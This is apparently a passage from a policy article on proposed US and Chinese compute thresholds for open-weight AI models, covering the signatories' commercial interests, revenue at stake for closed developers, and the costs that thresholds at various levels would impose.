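Like Nvidia, other signatories would profit from more open models. CoreWeave, Fireworks AI and Featherless sell computing power or hosting. DoorDash has adopted Chinese models as a cheaper alternative to American ones, according to eWeek. The Linux Foundation, with which Nagle is affiliated, also signed. That affiliation may have influenced his estimates, although his finding that open models had so far saved users fairly little does little to support the foundation's case.

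Closed developers have at least as much money at stake. If customers had switched to open models as Nagle and Yue simulated, closed developers would have lost at least $24.8 billion in revenue in 2025. In July, David Sacks accused the leading closed companies of wanting the government to "eliminate their open source competition" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Anthropic denies wanting a general ban, though the tests it proposes would be harder for open models to pass than for closed ones.

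OpenAI's signature does not fit Sacks's accusation very well. One explanation is that open models threaten the large closed companies less than he suggests. Taboga argues that customers buy a whole service, including software tools, support and legal guarantees, and that switching is costly. When Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, shares in the rival Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax fell 35% and 17% in two days, while Alphabet's fell 6.5%. Investors apparently expected the new model to take business mainly from other developers of open models. The evidence is only suggestive, because chip stocks were also falling and the war with Iran was escalating.

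### Which costs depend on the threshold

Even a rule that covers only a handful of very large models would have drawbacks. Their developers would have to test and wait before release. Hugging Face finds that interest in an open model peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average, so a developer that had to hold back its weights for 90 days might publish them after most potential users had moved on to something newer. Defenders and researchers would also lose the strongest open models, at least for a time, and foreign governments would have another reason to doubt American suppliers.

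A rule can also discourage developers it doesn't yet cover. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) estimates that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its short-term cost to the developer. Developers who release their weights anyway are counting on later benefits. If they think the government may lower the threshold before those benefits arrive, some will keep their next model closed.

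The other drawbacks arise only if the threshold is low enough to cover models that many people use. Half of all downloads from Hugging Face in 2025 were of models with about 406 million parameters or fewer. Training a 406-million-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.7 × 10^22 operations, less than 1/2,000 of the 10^26 threshold in the American and Chinese rules. A threshold of 10^26 would also exempt the models used in most published safety research and those small enough to run inside a car or a rescue drone. Brookings points out that waiting for a distant server can take too long in those settings.

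Businesses that pay by the token tend to use larger models, so lowering the threshold would affect them before users of smaller models. A threshold of 10^24 training operations would have covered DeepSeek-V3, which 16 companies were hosting in 2025. A rule at that level would begin to remove the cheap alternatives that hold prices down.

A threshold aimed at a particular dangerous ability has to come down as training gets more efficient, so a high threshold may not stay high. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, a threshold of 10^26 operations would fall to about 7 × 10^23 in a little under three years, low enough to cover an 8-billion-parameter model that runs on a laptop.
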